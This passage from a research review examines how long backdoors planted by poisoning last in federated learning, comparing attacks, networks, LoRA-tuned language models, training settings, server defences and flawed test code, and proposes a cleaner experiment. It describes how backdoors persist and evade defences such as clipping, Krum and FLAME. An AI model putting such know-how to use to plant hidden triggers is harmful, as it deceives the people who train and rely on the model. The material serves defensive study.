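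In its test of "data and model characteristics", the decentralised benchmark *BackDFL* changes the attack along with the dataset and the network. It uses IBA on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, A3FL on two handwriting datasets, and Neurotoxin on images of clothing and on movement data from smartphones. The network for the movement data has just two hidden layers, with 256 and 128 units, and about 0.18 million parameters. Neurotoxin's final backdoor accuracy there was 74% under a defence that clips other devices' updates. *BackDFL* attributes this to honest gradients in the dataset being similar from round to round, which makes a small malicious update easier to hide, but the simple network is an equally plausible cause.

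In *BackDFL*, only the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments share both a model (ResNet18) and an attack (IBA). Most defences lowered the highest backdoor accuracy more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but the backdoors still lasted more than 40 rounds under nearly all of the defences. This comparison isolates the effect of the dataset fairly well, but it can't show the effect of model size because both experiments use the same model.

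### Transformers and language models

In language models, a backdoor's lifespan depends strongly on the attack. Dao and colleagues also attacked a two-layer LSTM on Reddit, with the same layer width as the one in Zhang and colleagues' Neurotoxin experiments. Backdoor accuracy stayed above 95% for all 200 rounds after the attack, whereas the baseline backdoors in the Neurotoxin experiments dropped below 50% within 18. Dao and colleagues used model replacement, an attack window of 200 rounds and an unusual phrase about pasta from Astoria. Zhang and colleagues used clipped updates, a window of 40 rounds and mostly common phrases. These differences changed the lifespan at least elevenfold without a larger model, so a longer lifespan in GPT-2 than in an LSTM doesn't by itself imply that size is especially important.

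In ALBERT, the backdoor also stayed above 95% for 200 rounds. ALBERT has twelve layers but reuses the same weights in each, so it has only about 12 million parameters. Since neither backdoor faded much, the experiment can't show which network would have kept its backdoor longer, and the two networks had different tasks anyway.

The language models that organisations might tune together today are far larger than GPT-2. *When the Aggregator Cheats* uses models with eight billion parameters, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-2. But devices that tune such a model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, may change fewer weights than devices that train a small image classifier. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights. A model with 32 layers and two such matrices per layer would have 4.2 million trainable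 weights, compared with 11.2 million in ResNet18.

A backdoor planted through LoRA is stored in the same small set of weights that every honest update changes, so it could fade quickly. But it could last if honest updates are small, as they may be when the pretrained model already performs well. The frozen weights cannot store the backdoor, but the attacker can still change how inner layers respond to a trigger, because LoRA can add its matrices there. The frozen layers in federated transfer learning prevent this. Results from ResNet18 or federated transfer learning are therefore a poor guide to how long a LoRA backdoor will last.

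*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a study by Zhao and colleagues of federated instruction tuning, in which devices jointly train a language model to follow instructions. Poisoning less than 10% of the training data, spread over otherwise honest devices, produced a backdoor accuracy above 85%, and defences designed to find malicious devices failed to prevent it. This accuracy measures how well the backdoor was planted. Its lifespan may not be defined in this setting, because if the poisoned examples stay on the devices, those devices renew the backdoor whenever they take part, and there is no round in which the attacker leaves.

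*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses a design that federated experiments could adapt. It plants backdoors in a language model by poisoning film-review data or editing the weights directly. An honest user then trains the model on clean film reviews, followed by programming and mathematics problems. Like the data of honest devices in federated learning, the clean reviews come from the same task as the poisoned examples and can correct the false labels directly. The programming and mathematics problems test whether a backdoor also survives training on unrelated tasks. A federated version would need to average updates from many devices and use several model sizes, with the same proportion of trainable weights in each.

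## How training settings and test design change the result

The same backdoor in the same network can last for hundreds of rounds or disappear almost at once, depending on how the honest devices train. Most comparisons of architectures use a single set of training settings, and some of the underlying code contains errors. If a backdoor lasts longer in one network than in another, the difference may therefore come from the experiment rather than the networks.

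### How honest and malicious updates compete

Lachnit and Karame model federated training as a contest between two groups of devices. Let F_h be the honest group's error on its own data, F_m the malicious group's error on the backdoor task, and α the malicious share of all devices. The honest devices have learning rate η, and the malicious ones have a rate r times as high. If every device takes one training step per round, the global model changes according to

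wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (1 − α) η ∇F_h(wₜ) − α r η ∇F_m(wₜ)

and the backdoor error in the next round is F_m(wₜ₊₁). Suppose the two gradients are equally long and point in opposite directions. The model then moves towards the backdoor if αr is greater than 1 − α. With a tenth of the devices malicious, r has to exceed 9.

A model with a single weight shows what happens when the attacker leaves. Let the main task pull the weight towards 0 and the backdoor pull it towards 1, each with a gradient equal to the remaining distance. While both groups take part, the weight settles at

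αr / (1 − α + αr)

which is 0.5 for α = 0.1 and r = 9. The honest learning rate cancels out, because raising it with r fixed enlarges both updates equally. Once the attacker leaves, the malicious term disappears and the weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − η in each round, so a tenfold higher honest rate erases the backdoor about ten times as fast.

Lachnit and Karame also tested honest clients against an attacker in a very small network with one hidden layer. A higher learning rate for honest clients weakened the backdoor in this network even while the attacker was active. They give two reasons: honest updates gain influence, and large training steps make a network rely on more general features. The first reason applies fully only if the attacker keeps its own learning rate fixed or has left the training.

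In this equation, doubling the length of the honest gradients has the same effect as doubling the honest learning rate, so researchers can't separate these two causes by comparing two networks at a single learning rate.

The server can also multiply the average update by its own learning rate. In tests with a fixed pixel pattern, Dao and colleagues found that a higher server rate made the backdoor faster to plant and faster to fade. This matches the equation, in which the server rate scales both terms.

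### Honest settings and lifespan in ResNet20

Lachnit and Karame tested the honest clients' settings one at a time. They attacked a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds, starting at round 1,000, and continued training for 4,000 more. The honest clients' learning rate shrank by 0.1% per round. For each honest setting, they tried several values of the matching attacker setting and took the longest backdoor lifespan. The table shows the percentage drop in that lifespan. DarkFed is an attack that needs no data from the main task.

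| Honest setting | Change | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.05 to 0.5 | 87% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Momentum | 0.8 to 0.99 | 47% | 73% | 63% | 85% |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 96% | 70% | 100% | 62% |

Raising the number of local passes over the data from 2 to 20 cut the lifespans of all four backdoors by more than 91%, and reducing the batch size from 128 to 32 cut them by more than 70%.

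High momentum reduced main-task accuracy by up to 24.8 percentage points, whereas smaller batches reduced it by less than one point in most cases. A learning rate of 0.2 gave about the same main-task accuracy as 0.05.

A regression on all these runs linked lifespan most strongly to batch size, followed by weight decay. But it explained only about a sixth of the variation in lifespan, so the ranking is tentative.

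IBA, whose triggers can cause even an unpoisoned model to misclassify inputs, was an exception. For every honest-client learning rate tested, at least one attacker learning rate kept the backdoor's success rate above 50% for all 4,000 rounds.

### The recommended settings

Lachnit and Karame then searched 24 combinations of the honest clients' training settings for a good compromise between accuracy and resistance to backdoors. For this search, they shortened the attack to 100 rounds and the period after it to 1,000. The attacker could adapt its own settings, either one at a time or all together. They recommend a learning rate of 0.15, ten local passes and a batch size of 32.

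Without a server defence, Chameleon's lifespan fell from 312 rounds with the original settings to 0 with the recommended ones, mainly because the attack failed to plant the backdoor. Average backdoor accuracy during the attack fell from 72.3% to at most 12.3%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Main-task accuracy during the attack also fell, from 88.9% to between 84.4% and 84.7%.

The A3FL results are much better evidence of faster erasure. Against the strongest attacker, average backdoor accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 85.3% during the attack, but from 74.5% to 23.0% after it. The backdoor's lifespan dropped from at least 1,000 rounds to 14, and other attacker strategies gave lifespans of 3 to 13 rounds. Lachnit and Karame report a 2.9-point loss in main-task accuracy, which had practically vanished in the rounds after the attack.

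Much of this reduction comes from doing more honest training in each round. Each device holds about 500 images, so going from two passes in batches of 64 to ten passes in batches of 32 raises the number of training steps from about 16 to about 160. The honest learning rate after the attack also rose, from 0.002 in A3FL's original schedule to about 0.05 (0.15 after 1,100 rounds of decay). If erasure depended only on the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, ten times as many steps at 25 times the rate would reduce a lifespan of 1,000 rounds to 4, which is close to what Lachnit and Karame measured.

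They argue that the recommended settings add little or no computation overall, because ResNet20 reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. But each round makes ten passes over the selected devices' data instead of two, so the total rises from 494 passes to 1,640. The devices would do more than three times as much computation.

### The schedule behind the depth comparison

Chameleon's original experiments used very low honest learning rates late in training. According to the schedule that Lachnit and Karame extracted for CIFAR-10, the rate climbs to 0.2 by round 500 and then follows

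η(t) = max((400 − 0.2t) / 1500, 0.0001)

until the attack ends, when it becomes 0.005. At round 1,800, when Dai and Li started their attacks, the formula gives 0.027. Their attack with the striped-wall trigger lasted 230 rounds, so the honest devices spent roughly the last 30 of them at 0.0001. The attacker's rate was 0.01, a hundred times as high. Honest training therefore offered almost no resistance just before the attacker left, and afterwards continued at one fortieth of its peak rate.

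Neurotoxin's schedule has the same decline, but the learning rate stays at 0.0001 from round 2,000. In A3FL's schedule, the honest clients' learning rate drops suddenly when the attack begins. Lachnit and Karame reran A3FL with this rate held at 0.02 and changed nothing else. The backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79%, although main-task accuracy fell by up to 9.7%.

Dai and Li's comparisons of ResNet18 with ResNet34 describe how backdoors fade when honest devices train at a low learning rate. A higher rate could change the effect of depth if it shortened lifespans proportionally more in one network than in the other. In VGG17, for example, the backdoor's long lifespan disappeared entirely at a high honest rate. If a tenfold higher rate shortened every lifespan tenfold, Chameleon's backdoor would last 112 rounds in ResNet18 and 57 in ResNet34, still about twice as long in the shallower network.

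### One learning rate for different networks

Deeper networks generally need lower learning rates. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, derived that the best rate falls with depth L roughly as

η* ∝ L^(−3/2)

To test this, they trained networks of many depths at 80 learning rates and chose the rate with the lowest training error after one pass over the data. On CIFAR-10, the fitted exponent was −1.34 for plain convolutional networks and −1.44 for ResNets.

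Under the depth^(−1.5) scaling rule for learning rates, each residual block counts as one unit of depth, as does each layer outside the blocks. This gives ResNet18 a depth of 10 and ResNet34 a depth of 18. Since (18/10)^(−1.5) ≈ 0.41, a learning rate that suits ResNet18 is about 2.4 times too high for ResNet34. From VGG16 to VGG19, the mismatch is only about 1.3-fold.

In Dai and Li's results, a mismatch of this size could explain the fall in Chameleon's lifespan but not all of the fall in the baseline's. This assumes that the ResNet34 figures belong to the striped-wall trigger and that lifespan is inversely proportional to the relative learning rate. The mismatch would then cut Chameleon's lifespan from 1,120 rounds to about 460, below the measured 567. It would cut the baseline's from 215 rounds to about 90, but the measured lifespan was only 13.

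This calculation is only a rough guide, because Wu and colleagues measured the best rate at the start of training, while Dai and Li attacked 1,800 rounds in. Wu and colleagues also used ResNets without the standard batch normalisation, and adding it steepened the exponent to −1.70. By contrast, *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) found that normalisation layers partly removed the mismatch between depths.

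Residual connections can also affect which learning rates are usable. In *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), a plain 44-layer network trained only at an initial rate of 0.001, while its residual counterpart and the shallower networks of both kinds trained at 0.01. If an experimenter trained each network at the rate that worked for it, honest devices would take much smaller steps in the plain 44-layer network, and a backdoor might last longer there for that reason alone.

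In their study of structural compatibility, Wang and colleagues report a single learning-rate schedule for all the networks they compare. The rate starts at 0.1 and drops halfway and three quarters of the way through training. One schedule is unlikely to suit ResNets, a VGG, a DenseNet and a vision transformer equally well, so some of the differences in backdoor accuracy may reflect how well each network trained.

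### Data skew, FedProx and server defences

Dai and Li also changed other parts of the experiment while keeping ResNet18 and the CIFAR-100 bicycle trigger. The table compares how these changes and a move to ResNet34 affect Chameleon's lifespan. The lifespans use a 50% threshold, except in the ResNet34 row, which uses 40%.

| Change | Lifespan before | Lifespan after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to ResNet34 (CIFAR-10) | 1,120 | 567 | 0.51 |
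| More uneven data (Dirichlet 0.9 to 0.5) | 661 | 261 | 0.39 |
| Most uneven data (Dirichlet 0.9 to 0.2) | 661 | 393 | 0.59 |
| FedProx instead of federated averaging | 661 | 1,522 | 2.30 |
| Random noise added by the server | 661 | 150 | 0.23 |
| Krum | 661 | 72 | 0.11 |
| FLAME | 661 | 102 | 0.15 |

Five of the six changes to the experiment altered the backdoor's lifespan by a larger factor than the deeper network did. The sixth, the most uneven division of the data, altered it by almost as large a factor. If one of these conditions also differed between the architectures being compared, the result would be very hard to interpret.

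The result is different for the weaker attacks, as depth affected the baseline more than any of these conditions did. The baseline's lifespan fell about 17-fold in ResNet34, whereas FLAME, the harshest defence in this test, cut it about eightfold, from 133 rounds to 17.

FedProx is a variant of federated averaging for devices with dissimilar data. It adds a penalty to each device's training error,

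(μ/2) ‖w − wₜ‖²

which holds the device's copy w close to the global model wₜ. Honest updates are then smaller, much as they would be with a lower learning rate, so it makes sense that the backdoor lasted longer. Chameleon's lifespan also rose under FedProx with more uneven data, from 261 to 422 rounds and from 393 to 508. Neurotoxin's rose from 112 to 472 rounds in the least uneven case but fell from 230 to 187 in the middle one.

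All three defences ran alongside norm clipping. Krum keeps only the update closest to the others, and FLAME removes updates that fall outside the main cluster. Either can shorten a backdoor's lifespan by weakening it during the attack. Krum may also speed up erasure, because a single device's update can move the model further than an average of ten.

A defence can raise a backdoor's peak accuracy while shortening its lifespan. Dao and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by a fixed pixel pattern in ResNet18, and compared ordinary averaging with a server that takes the median of each coordinate. Switching from averaging to the median raised peak backdoor accuracy from 70.5% to 90.9% but cut the lifespan from 263 rounds to 6. On handwritten characters, another defence, RFA, lengthened the lifespan from 48 rounds to 156.

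### Errors in the test code

Defences against poisoning are often tested weakly. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on these defences and identified six recurring pitfalls. About 30% of the papers tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models resist poisoning even without a defence, and 40% used simplistic attacks.

Dao and colleagues found errors in the attacks' code. Most attacks add the trigger after normalising the image, whereas a real trigger would be in the photograph before any processing. Normalisation typically subtracts a mean from each pixel value and divides by a standard deviation. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, black (0) becomes −2 and white (1) becomes 2. A trigger pixel set to 3 after this step would correspond to a brightness of 1.25, which is impossible in a photograph. The network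 might learn such a pixel unusually well.

They also report that A3FL's code limits poisoned inputs to the range from −2 to 2, although valid inputs lie between 0 and 1, and that correcting this made the attack significantly less effective. Whether the range is wrong depends on how the inputs are normalised, since −2 to 2 would be right for the pixels in the example above. A3FL's backdoor in ResNet18 still lasted for the full 300 rounds after the attack in their own benchmark, so its persistence there doesn't depend on the error.

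Neurotoxin's experiments used the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it, so high backdoor accuracy could mean that the network had memorised particular images rather than learned a trigger. This matters when comparing networks of different sizes, because a network with more capacity may memorise more. The original experiment also relabelled images from only one class, while most other studies relabel images from all classes.

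Dao and colleagues found that Chameleon and Neurotoxin also depend on whether the malicious devices share one dataset, as they did in the original experiments. With separate datasets, each device selects different weights or learns different features. Dao and colleagues suggest that the backdoor then spreads over more of the network and overlaps more with the weights that honest devices use.

Networks with the same name can differ greatly in accuracy when an attack begins. The ResNet18 in their benchmark had a main-task accuracy of 74% at that point, compared with about 92% in Dai and Li's experiments.

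### A test that would isolate architecture

The original ResNet paper (He et al.) already describes suitable networks. For CIFAR-10, it includes plain and residual versions with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers, and the two versions at each depth have the same width and number of parameters. The 56-layer pair is probably unsuitable because the plain version trains poorly, which leaves six networks at three depths.

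The deeper network would still have more parameters. The 44-layer network has 42 convolutional layers in its main part and the 20-layer network has 18, so multiplying the deeper network's width by √(18/42) ≈ 0.65 would make the parameter counts about equal. Since width may itself affect persistence, the test should include the 44-layer network at both its original and reduced widths.

Each network needs its own learning rate for honest clients, chosen for main-task accuracy in training runs without an attacker. Even then, a network with a lower tuned rate may keep its backdoor longer only because its weights move less. Repeating the test at half and twice the tuned rate would show whether the ranking of the networks changes. Recording the norm of the honest updates would show how much of any difference in persistence they explain.

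The attack should begin at the same main-task accuracy in every network and continue until backdoor accuracy reaches a fixed level, such as 95%. The clipping bound should be the same multiple of the typical norm of an honest update in each network.

Every network should be tested with both a fixed pixel pattern and a semantic trigger. The pixel pattern must be added to the image before normalisation, and the test images must be different from the ones the attacker trained on. Each network also needs a matching run without an attacker as a baseline.

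A backdoor's lifespan needs to be measured at more than one accuracy threshold, because two networks could have equal lifespans at 50% and very different ones at 20%. In the surveillance-video experiments by Kaur and colleagues, backdoor accuracy fell quickly to 40% but then lingered below that level for hundreds of rounds. In the most persistent case, it had not settled below 20% after 919 rounds.

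For each trigger, the lifespans L could be analysed with the model

log L = a + b log(d/20) + c s + e s log(d/20) + uᵢ

where d is the number of layers and s is 1 for networks with residual connections and 0 for plain ones. The term uᵢ is the effect of chance in repetition i, in which all networks share the same division of data and the same sequence of selected devices. If b = −1, doubling the depth of a plain network halves the lifespan. The coefficient c gives the effect of residual connections at 20 layers, and e shows whether they change the effect of depth. Backdoors that outlast the experiment should enter the analysis as "at least" values.

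Repeating experiments with enough random seeds is essential. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested defences for federated systems that detect network intrusions. With three seeds, their method appeared to beat a rival by a large and statistically significant margin on one dataset. With six seeds, the average backdoor accuracies were 40% and 59%, and the difference was no longer significant.

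The number of runs needed depends on how much backdoor lifespans vary by chance, which nobody has measured for these networks. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 1.6, detecting a twofold difference with 80% probability takes about nine runs per network. Using the same data and devices for each network could reduce that number. Two or three runs would be enough to detect a difference as large as the baseline's 17-fold drop.
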